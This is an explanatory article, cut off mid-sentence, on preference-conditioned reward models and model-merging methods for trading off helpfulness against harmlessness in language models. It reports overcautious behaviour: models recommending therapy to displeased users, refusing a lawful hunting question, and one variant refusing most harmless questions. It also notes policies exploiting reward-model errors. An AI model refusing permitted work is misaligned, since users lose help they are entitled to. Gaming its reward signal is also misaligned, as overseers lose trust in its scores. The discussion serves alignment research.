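# Preference-conditioned reward models and Pareto-front learning for trading off helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

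## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the weights that trade them off

Multi-objective alignment trains language models to meet several objectives at once and to shift the balance between them on request. An objective is any quality on which responses are scored. The most common pair is helpfulness, which is how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness, which is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. Ordinary training sets the balance between objectives once, so every user of the finished model gets the same one.

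Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let whoever runs the model set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. That person supplies a preference vector, w, with one non-negative weight per objective and weights that sum to 1. For example, w = (0.8, 0.2) gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2. Some papers list harmlessness first, and some write α or λ instead of w. A model that takes w as an input is called preference-conditioned, and a single trained model can behave differently for different weights. Some methods feed w to the language model itself, through its prompt or a small set of added parameters. Others feed it to a separate scoring model, which steers the language model without retraining it.

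### Where the two objectives collide

On most requests, helpfulness and harmlessness hardly conflict. A good answer to a question about baking bread, for example, is helpful and contains little that could be harmful. The two objectives conflict when the information that would help the user is also the information that does the damage. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesize methamphetamine. A thorough, accurate procedure rates as extremely harmful, but it also rates as helpful, because the paper defines helpfulness only by the quality, clarity and relevance of the information.

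A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and there is usually a possible answer in between. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows three answers from one adjustable system to a user who wants to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer lists ways to exaggerate and invent claims. With all the weight on harmlessness, it tells the user not to break the law and suggests legal ways to save on insurance. With equal weights, it is still framed as advice on not getting caught, but much of the advice is to file accurate, documented claims and to see a lawyer when in doubt.

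Training pushes models strongly towards refusal because refusing is easy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early Anthropic models that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The paper explains that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score on a dangerous prompt, and a model only needs to recognize such prompts to give that reply. Helpfulness takes more skill, so it lagged behind. Models can also refuse lawful requests. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), a model with all the weight on harmlessness refused to say which animals one can hunt for fun. At equal weights, the same model named the animals and added a reminder about licences and local law.

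Bai and colleagues also measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained scoring models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data did far worse on the other kind than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, because the features that made a response win in one dataset made it lose in the other.

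The effect was smaller in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of what looks like a conflict between values is a failure to tell requests apart, and better models will reduce it, although the conflict in the methamphetamine case would remain even if the model classified requests perfectly.

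### What the datasets label

The comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected became a standard dataset known as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for red-teaming. The team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and the researchers' choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

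Two features of this design matter for trading off the objectives. First, each comparison has a single label, so the data do not show how the same two responses rank on both objectives. Second, red-teamers always continued with the worse response, so the data contain many examples of behaviour to avoid but very few of skilled responses to dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues called this missing skill "hostage negotiation", by which they meant explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

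BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, labels the same responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B write several answers to each red-team prompt. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The larger release has 333,963 annotated pairs from 16,851 prompts, with 361,903 comparisons for each objective.

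The harmlessness ranking always places safe answers above unsafe ones. Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a reply that engages with a dangerous question and defuses it can count as safe, just as a refusal can. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 82% of the time, but only 62% of the time on helpfulness rankings and 61% on harmlessness rankings. The noise in these rankings carries over to any model trained on them.

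*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Humans and AI annotated the data jointly. The 166,800 comparisons come in a "dual" form, which ranks helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a "single" form, in which annotators pick the better answer overall. Comparing the two forms can test whether separate labels help. In matches against the untuned Alpaca2, the version tuned on single labels won 84.3% of the time on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness, and the version tuned on dual labels won 87.4% and 94.0%. The dual-label version did better, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the separate labels, because that version was also trained with a different algorithm, one that treats safety as a constraint.

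### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

A comparison is only a record of which response won. To train on it, researchers first fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

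$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A harmlessness score of 4 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 4 from another.

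The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes the language model to earn high scores. The language model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Reward alone is a poor target because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against one of them. The two models' scores for the policy were similar up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for tuning scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors.

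The standard safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, or reference policy π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term averages log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. But Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that they could have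 done without the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the best policy. The formula is impractical to apply directly because the rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which takes too much computation.

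Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of their rewards. The remaining loss involves only the policy and the reference model:

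$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, using the comparison data directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Any language model can also be read as a reward model when compared with a reference model. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the language model to its probability under the reference model.

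### Dominance, weights and a worked example

When each response has two scores, one per objective, "better" needs a definition. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definitions. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. An option is Pareto optimal if no available option dominates it, and the scores of all the Pareto-optimal options make up the Pareto front. Along the front, no objective can rise unless another falls. Weak Pareto optimality requires only that no alternative score strictly higher on every objective.

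Suppose a risky request has three possible answers, with made-up scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0 | 10 |
| B: safe partial answer | 6 | 8 |
| C: full answer | 10 | 0 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal. If we add a politer refusal at (2, 10) that points the user to a lawful alternative, A is no longer Pareto optimal, because the new refusal is equally harmless and more helpful. A is still weakly Pareto optimal, since no response scores above 10 for harmlessness.

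Dominance rules out some responses, but choosing among the rest requires the preference vector. Nearly all methods apply it by linear scalarization, which means taking a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose the polite refusal is left out again and u is the weight on helpfulness, so that w = (u, 1 − u). Then A scores 10 − 10u, B scores 8 − 2u, and C scores 10u. The refusal, A, scores highest when u is below 0.25, the safe partial answer, B, when u is between 0.25 and two-thirds, and the full answer, C, when u is above two-thirds.

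If the partial answer is worse and scores (4, 4), it is still undominated, because it is more helpful than A and less harmful than C. But no weighting selects it, because its weighted sum is 4 whatever the weights, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5. The selected answer therefore jumps from refusal straight to full compliance at u = 0.5.

Optimization researchers have known about this limit for decades. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the usual terms, calling a point on the front supported if some weighted sum picks it out, as with B at (6, 8), and unsupported if none does, as with (4, 4). If we plot the answers with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the sum means moving that line outward until it is about to pass the last point. If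 the front bulges outward, each point can be reached with some slope, but if part of it curves inward, the line stops at the two ends of that part and never reaches the points between them. This is why the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that linear weighting tends towards extreme solutions when nobody knows the front's shape in advance.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that a solution that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives is Pareto optimal if every weight is positive. If some weight is zero, as when one objective gets all the weight, the solution is at least weakly Pareto optimal. The converse, that every point on the Pareto front maximizes some weighted sum, requires the attainable scores to form a convex shape, one without hollows.

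Zhong and colleagues argue that language models meet this condition. Under their theorem, linear scalarization recovers the entire front if the policy can represent every probability distribution over responses and can reach the maximum for every w. A policy can give different answers on different attempts, and one that refuses half the time and complies fully the other half averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Allowing such mixtures fills in the hollow, so (4, 4) is no longer on the front.

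This is mathematically sound, but a user who asks once gets either a refusal or the full dangerous answer, and the average describes neither. Equal weights do not determine the mixture, since every blend of A and C has a weighted sum of 5. The KL penalty breaks the tie. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, then with β = 1 and equal weights the exact solution above puts 42% on refusal, 42% on the full answer and 16% on the partial answer at (4, 4). With the better partial answer at (6, 8), the same calculation puts 79% on it. Average scores may therefore change smoothly with the weights while the model changes only how often it gives one extreme answer or the other, and averages alone cannot distinguish this from a gradual change in the answers themselves.

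Other ways to combine rewards can select answers in the concave part of the Pareto front. The weighted Tchebycheff function, which Zhong and colleagues also support, multiplies each objective's shortfall from an ideal by that objective's weight and minimizes the largest result. With an ideal of (10, 10) and a choice among single answers, it selects (4, 4) for any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Linear scalarization is still the default, largely because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so it works with existing training code unchanged.

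### Grading a whole set of trade-offs

Testing an adjustable model with a weight vector w gives one point, the model's mean scores over a set of test prompts. Comparing two such models therefore means comparing two sets of points, and papers in this field mostly reduce each set to one or two numbers. Lin and colleagues, for instance, test eleven vectors spaced 0.1 apart, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and report hypervolume and mean inner product.

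Hypervolume (HV) is the size of the region of score space that the results dominate, measured from a reference point that the evaluator picks. With two objectives, it is an area. If the reference point for the original A, B and C is (−1, −1), each answer spans a rectangle from that point to its own position, and HV is the area that the rectangles cover together. B's rectangle is 7 wide and 9 high, so its area is 63. A adds an area of 2 above it and C adds 4 to its right, for a total of 69.

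A model that ignores its weights and always gives answer B scores 63 out of a possible 69, or about 91% of the hypervolume. If the reference point is moved to (0, 0), the rectangles for A and C have zero area, so this model and one that follows its weights both score 48. Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which point. A model that applies its weights in reverse, refusing when the user wants help and complying when the user wants safety, still scores 69.

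Mean inner product (MIP) makes up for this. For each tested w it takes the weighted sum of the scores that the model actually produced under that w, then averages over the N vectors tested:

$$\mathrm{MIP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w^{(n)} \cdot q^{(n)}$$

Here q⁽ⁿ⁾ is the pair of scores obtained at w⁽ⁿ⁾. Suppose we test the weights (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). A model that follows the weights answers A, B and C in turn and scores 10, 7 and 10, so its MIP is 9. The model that always answers B scores 8, 7 and 6, for a MIP of 7. The model that reverses the weights answers C, B and A and scores 0, 7 and 0, for a MIP of about 2.3.

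MIP has a weakness too, because it depends on which weights the evaluator tests. Over eleven evenly spaced weight vectors, the obedient model's MIP drops from 9 to about 8.1 even though its behaviour hasn't changed, because the extreme weights, where it scores best, make up a smaller share of the test. The constant model's MIP stays at 7.

### One training run for every preference vector

The direct way to build a model for a given w is multi-objective RLHF. Researchers train one reward model per objective, fix w, and run ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum:

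$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The resulting model fits only the w used in training, so a user who wants a slightly different balance needs another model to be trained. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that reinforcement learning is already unstable and that conflicting objectives make it more so.

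Their remedy was to carry DPO over to several objectives. Take pairs labelled for helpfulness, together with a trained reward model r₂ for harmlessness, and write Δ for the difference between the log probability ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, as in DPO but without the β. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\Delta \;-\; \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,y^{+}) - r_2(x,y^{-})\big)\right)$$

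The second term adjusts each helpfulness comparison for harmlessness. If the more helpful response is also much more harmful, the bracket is negative and subtracting it raises the total, so the loss is small even if the policy has not learned to favour that response. This effect grows with w₂. Because the loss divides by w₁, helpfulness must have a nonzero weight. On a 10,000-example subset of BeaverTails and on long-form question answering, the method matched or beat multi-objective RLHF with about a third of the computation. Each run was also more stable, but Zhou and colleagues still had to train one model per preference vector.

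Storing all these models is the easier half of the problem, thanks to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each large parameter matrix W₀ and learn only an update to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

The bold letters here are matrices, not answers A and B. If W₀ turns 4,096 inputs into 4,096 outputs, **A** reduces the inputs to a few numbers, perhaps 8, and **B** expands those back to 4,096. The rank is how many numbers there are in between. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's parameter count for the matrix as rank × (inputs + outputs), compared with inputs × outputs for the full matrix. In this example, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, 1/256 of the full matrix's 16.8 million. **B** starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training,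 an engineer can add the product **BA** to W₀ and run the result at the original speed.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, saving only the adapter reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. Zhong and colleagues count nearly 20 million parameters in a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, so keeping one for each of eleven preference vectors takes little storage.

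Training time shrinks much less than storage, since every step still passes text through the whole network. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues raised training speed only from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor. The training time needed to cover the range of weights therefore still depends on the number of runs, one for each weight vector. In steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 vectors, three require 66, and four require 286.

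Lee and colleagues measured the GPU time needed for the smallest of these cases, using a 7-billion-parameter model and BeaverTails. Eleven runs of multi-objective RLHF, one per preference vector, took 101.94 GPU hours, or a little over nine hours each. Training one model that receives w in its prompt took 8.95 GPU hours.

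## Rewarded Soups: averaging separately trained models

Rewarded Soups reduces the number of training runs from one per preference vector to one per objective. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from a single model that already follows instructions. They make one copy per objective and tune each copy by reinforcement learning on that objective's reward alone. With two objectives, this gives a helpfulness expert with parameters θ₁ and a harmlessness expert with parameters θ₂. To serve a user with preference vector w, they average the two sets of parameters, number by number:

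$$\theta(w) = w_1\,\theta_1 + w_2\,\theta_2$$

At w = (0.8, 0.2), a parameter that equals 0.50 in the helpfulness expert and 0.30 in the harmlessness expert becomes 0.46. The averaged network has the same size and speed as the original. If the experts are low-rank adapters on the same frozen matrix W₀, the average is W₀ + w₁**B**₁**A**₁ + w₂**B**₂**A**₂, and an operator stores only the base model and two adapters. At the training speed Lee and colleagues measured for multi-objective RLHF, two experts would take under 19 GPU hours to train, less than a fifth of the time needed for eleven preference vectors.

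Using the user's weights w directly as the averaging coefficients is a shortcut. In the original method, Rame and colleagues try many coefficients and keep the ones whose merged model scores best on validation data under w. In their image-captioning experiments, both approaches came close to the best available result.

### Linear mode connectivity

It is not obvious that averaging parameters should work, because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged when (a, b) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of these two settings is (0, 0), which returns zero for every input.

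Averaging works when the models have linear mode connectivity (LMC), a term that Frankle and colleagues coined in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). Two models are linearly connected if the loss, the error that training minimizes, has no significant barrier along the straight line between their parameters. In the terms of *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), there is a loss barrier if the loss somewhere on that line is clearly higher than at the worse endpoint.

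Rame and colleagues restate the property for rewards. For every objective k and every w, they require

$$r_k(w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2) \;\ge\; w_1\, r_k(\theta_1) + w_2\, r_k(\theta_2)$$

where r_k(θ) is the mean reward of the model with parameters θ. The right-hand side is also the average score of a system that picks one of the two experts at random for each prompt, with probabilities w₁ and w₂. LMC therefore only ensures that merging does no worse than this lottery. The claim that merged models are Pareto optimal is much stronger, and Rame and colleagues state it as a separate working hypothesis.

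The main reason to expect linear mode connectivity (LMC) is that the models start from the same weights. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) describes Frankle and colleagues' finding that training runs that share their first epochs end up linearly connected. Fine-tuned experts share far more, because they have all of pretraining in common and stay close together afterwards. Rame and colleagues show that for nearby models, averaging the parameters is almost the same as averaging the outputs, and that the error shrinks with the square of the distance between the models.

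Recent tests on language models give mixed results. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), interpolating between two code-writing models reproduced a trade-off that otherwise required a family of reinforcement learning runs. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between adapters trained for mathematical reasoning with different algorithms. Some pairs were connected, but moving from an adapter trained with a method called RIFT to one trained with DPO, the loss on correct answers rose from 3.82 to 8.64 past the midpoint. DPO's longer solutions inflate this measure, but the paper still concludes that interpolation destroyed the solution. Sharing a base model therefore doesn't guarantee that two models can be merged safely.

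### The language experiments

Rame and colleagues ran their language experiments on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train a low-rank adapter for each expert. In the two summarization tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long.

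As the coefficients moved from one expert to the other, the merged models scored above the straight line between the experts, as LMC requires. Their front also passed through the point reached by a model trained directly on the average of the two rewards. The paper measures hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With two training runs, Rewarded Soups came close to matching multi-objective RLHF, which used a whole series of runs. Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 on Reuters news, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

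One set of sample summaries suggests that the merged models' answers change gradually, at least in this task. The source article was about mob killings of suspected vampires in Malawi. The completeness expert's summary mentioned the killings and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The faithfulness expert's summary read only, "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As the faithfulness expert's coefficient increased, the merged models' summaries lost a few details at a time. At 0.8, the summary still mentioned arrests but no longer the embassy.

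None of these experiments tests the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The assistant task uses prompts from HH-RLHF, but its four reward models, which differ in architecture and training, all score whether an answer is adequate. This is the easy case for merging, which Rame and colleagues found compares best with multi-objective RLHF when the rewards are similar. In image captioning, multi-objective RLHF did better when one of the two metrics was an outlier. They acknowledge that results are likely to be worse when rewards are fully opposed, since this pushes the experts further apart.

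### What averaging leaves to chance

The experts are trained only at the vertices, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lee and colleagues point out that every trade-off in between comes from a combination rule applied afterwards, and no training step optimizes it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show what can go wrong with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

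The first expert ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal weights, Rewarded Soups returns their midpoint, (2, 0), where the weighted reward is −3.5. The best model is at (2, −0.6), where the weighted reward is −2.6. Because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, the best model is 80% of the way from the first expert to the second in y, but only 50% in x. Averaging can't reach that point because it moves every parameter by the same proportion.

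Better coefficients fix only part of this. The best point on the line between the two experts has coefficients of about 0.29 and 0.71 and scores about −2.86, so no merged model reaches the optimum. The merged model that comes closest does not use the weights the user asked for.

Rame and colleagues derive a limit on how much reward the best merged model can lose, assuming that rewards are quadratic and that each parameter affects them independently. If each expert beats the other by the same margin Δ on its own objective, then at equal weights their bound simplifies to

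$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2 \Delta$$

M is the largest ratio, across all parameters, between the two rewards' sensitivities. If the sensitivities are equal, M = 1 and there is no loss. The loss is at most about 3% of Δ when M = 2 and 17% when M = 10. Nobody knows M for a real language model, so the formula is more useful for explaining the loss than for predicting its size.

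*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared merging with picking the model trained at the nearest weight, using PKU-SafeRLHF. When both objectives count, merging came closer on average to models trained directly for the target weights. But at a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the merged models never reached the scores of the directly trained model. The experiment used a single random seed, so the size of that shortfall is uncertain.

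### Bone Soups: mixed rewards and corrected coefficients

Xie and colleagues change the models that are averaged by training each one on a mixture of rewards in which one objective dominates. If the dominant weight is β, the first model optimizes βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ and the second optimizes (1 − β)r₁ + βr₂. In the two-parameter example with β = 0.6, the two models end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their midpoint is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point.

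These models no longer sit at the vertices, so w needs converting into merging coefficients c₁ and c₂. Xie and colleagues choose coefficients that make the models' training weights add up to the requested weights. For two objectives, this gives

$$c_1 = \frac{w_1 - (1-\beta)}{2\beta - 1}, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1$$

With β = 0.6, a request for (0.6, 0.4) returns the first model unchanged, while a request for (1, 0) returns three times the first model minus twice the second. Only requests with a helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6 fall between the two trained models. The rest are extrapolations, which LMC does not cover because it concerns only the line between two models. A larger β reduces the extrapolation but brings back some of the original problem. Xie and colleagues choose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running 20% of the training and comparing hypervolumes.

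On HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-2 7B, Bone Soups reached a hypervolume of 1.24 and a mean inner product of 2.11, compared with 1.06 and 1.70 for Rewarded Soups. Xie and colleagues also measured controllability, the share of pairs of preference vectors whose scores on both objectives are in the same order as their weights. Bone Soups scored 1.00 and Rewarded Soups 0.84. Eleven vectors form 55 pairs, so Rewarded Soups put about nine pairs in the wrong order.

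The conversion matters as much as the new models. In long-form question answering, when Xie and colleagues merged the same models using w directly, the result did worse than Rewarded Soups on one of three trade-offs and worse than the full method on all three. Some of the gain on HH-RLHF, however, may come from another step, in which Bone Soups pushes each merged model further from the starting model by an amount tuned on validation data. This step improved the helpfulness-harmlessness front and could be added to Rewarded Soups as well. All the HH-RLHF scores come from small reward models that agree with human choices about 73% of the time, and the paper includes no human evaluation.

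### Pareto Merging: learning the merge

Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups both have to keep every model that goes into the average. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, keep one merged model and add a small part that depends on w:

$$\theta(w) = \theta_{\text{merged}} + w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2$$

M₁ and M₂ are low-rank matrices that share most of their parameters. Chen and Kwok take the fine-tuned models as given and learn these matrices in one short run. At each step they draw a random w, build the corresponding model and adjust the matrices to improve it for that w, so training covers intermediate weights. They combine the objectives with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function instead of a weighted sum.

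Pareto Merging was tested only on image classifiers. To combine a model trained on satellite scenes with one trained on traffic signs, it stored 114.0 million parameters, while Rewarded Soups stored 226.7 million. With all the weight on satellite scenes, Pareto Merging reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the same merging technique without the adjustable part.

Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work, and the benefits may not carry over. Low-rank adapters already take up little storage, so reducing it further matters less. The training signal is a bigger obstacle. The stronger version of the method trains merged models to make confident predictions on unlabelled data, because confidence tends to go with accuracy in classification, but a language model can assign as high a probability to a harmful answer as to a refusal.

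### Adding and scaling parameter differences

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use "preference vector" in a different sense. Their vector is a difference between the parameters of two models, with billions of entries, and has nothing to do with the weights w. To build one for helpfulness, they train one model with DPO on the usual comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so that it learns to be unhelpful. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives φ_help. They build φ_harmless in the same way and add both to the base model:

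$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\varphi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\varphi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The scaling coefficients η are independent of each other and may be negative. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with both set to 1, reward models rated the method more helpful but less harmless than Rewarded Soups for all three base models. Human raters agreed, giving it a higher win rate for helpfulness (78% against 38%) and a slightly lower one for harmlessness (52% against 59%).

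The comparison also changes the training algorithm, since Liang and colleagues trained the Rewarded Soups experts with PPO. When they rebuilt their own vectors with PPO, the results changed sharply. These are the figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with refusals counted on harmless factual questions:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (PPO) | 1.814 | 5.573 | 18.9% |
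| Liang and colleagues, DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 10.1% |
| Liang and colleagues, PPO | 2.474 | 5.926 | 69.8% |

The PPO version beats Rewarded Soups on both reward-model scores but refuses most of the harmless questions. The choice of algorithm therefore matters at least as much here as how the models are combined, and a model can score high on both objectives and still be of little use.

Training on swapped labels appears to help. On the same base model, using only the positive half of each vector lowered helpfulness to 1.454 and harmlessness to 1.265. But part of the gain may come from taking a bigger step, because subtracting a nearly opposite update also makes the vector longer. If the two halves are equally long, the angle that Liang and colleagues measured between them makes the full helpfulness vector about 1.85 times as long as either half.

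Liang and colleagues found that scores changed smoothly as they varied the coefficients from −1 to 1, but they offer no rule for choosing the coefficients. They tried several values on validation data and settled on 1. A user who wants w = (0.8, 0.2) would have to search for a suitable pair in the same way.

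## Panacea: preference weights inside a low-rank adapter

Rewarded Soups and similar methods train a few models and then combine them. The alternative is to make the preference vector w an input during training, so that one set of parameters learns to handle every value of w. Researchers developed this approach on small networks before applying it to language models.

### Pareto hypernetworks

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, named the task Pareto-front learning and tackled it with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. Their hypernetwork h takes w and returns a full set of parameters θ = h(w; ψ), where ψ stands for its own parameters. Each training step draws a random w, generates the matching network, runs it on a batch of examples and adjusts ψ to reduce the weighted sum of the losses ℓ. *Pareto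 Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of this goal:

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\textstyle\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i\big(h(w;\psi)\big)\Big]$$

In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits, and the objectives were to identify the upper-left one and the lower-right one. The hypernetwork trained in 12 minutes and reached a hypervolume of 2.90, compared with 45 minutes in total and 2.85 for five separate networks, one per weight vector. On several datasets, the generated networks beat networks trained for the same w, which Navon and colleagues attributed to sharing parameters across weights. *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (2022) later reported better fronts with a similar design.

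Hypernetworks are hard to scale to language models. In the basic design, the hypernetwork's last layer computes every parameter of the target network from a set of shared features. With 100 features, as in the digit experiment, that layer needs about 100 parameters for each one it generates, or 700 billion for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Navon and colleagues could shrink the hypernetwork by generating the target network in chunks, but the largest network they generated had 11.4 million parameters, about 600 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating only a low-rank adapter would still mean producing nearly 20 million numbers for each w, and Zhong and colleagues expected such training to be difficult and unstable.

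### Weights as singular values

Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, avoids the problem by letting w set only two numbers in each matrix. It uses a variant of LoRA that writes the update in the form of a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W = W_0 + \mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{V}^{\top}$$

The matrix **Σ** is zero except along its diagonal. Each diagonal entry, called a singular value, sets the strength of a pair of columns, one from **U** and one from **V**. A training penalty keeps the columns close to perpendicular, so that the pairs change the model in different directions.

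With two objectives, Panacea uses ten such pairs:

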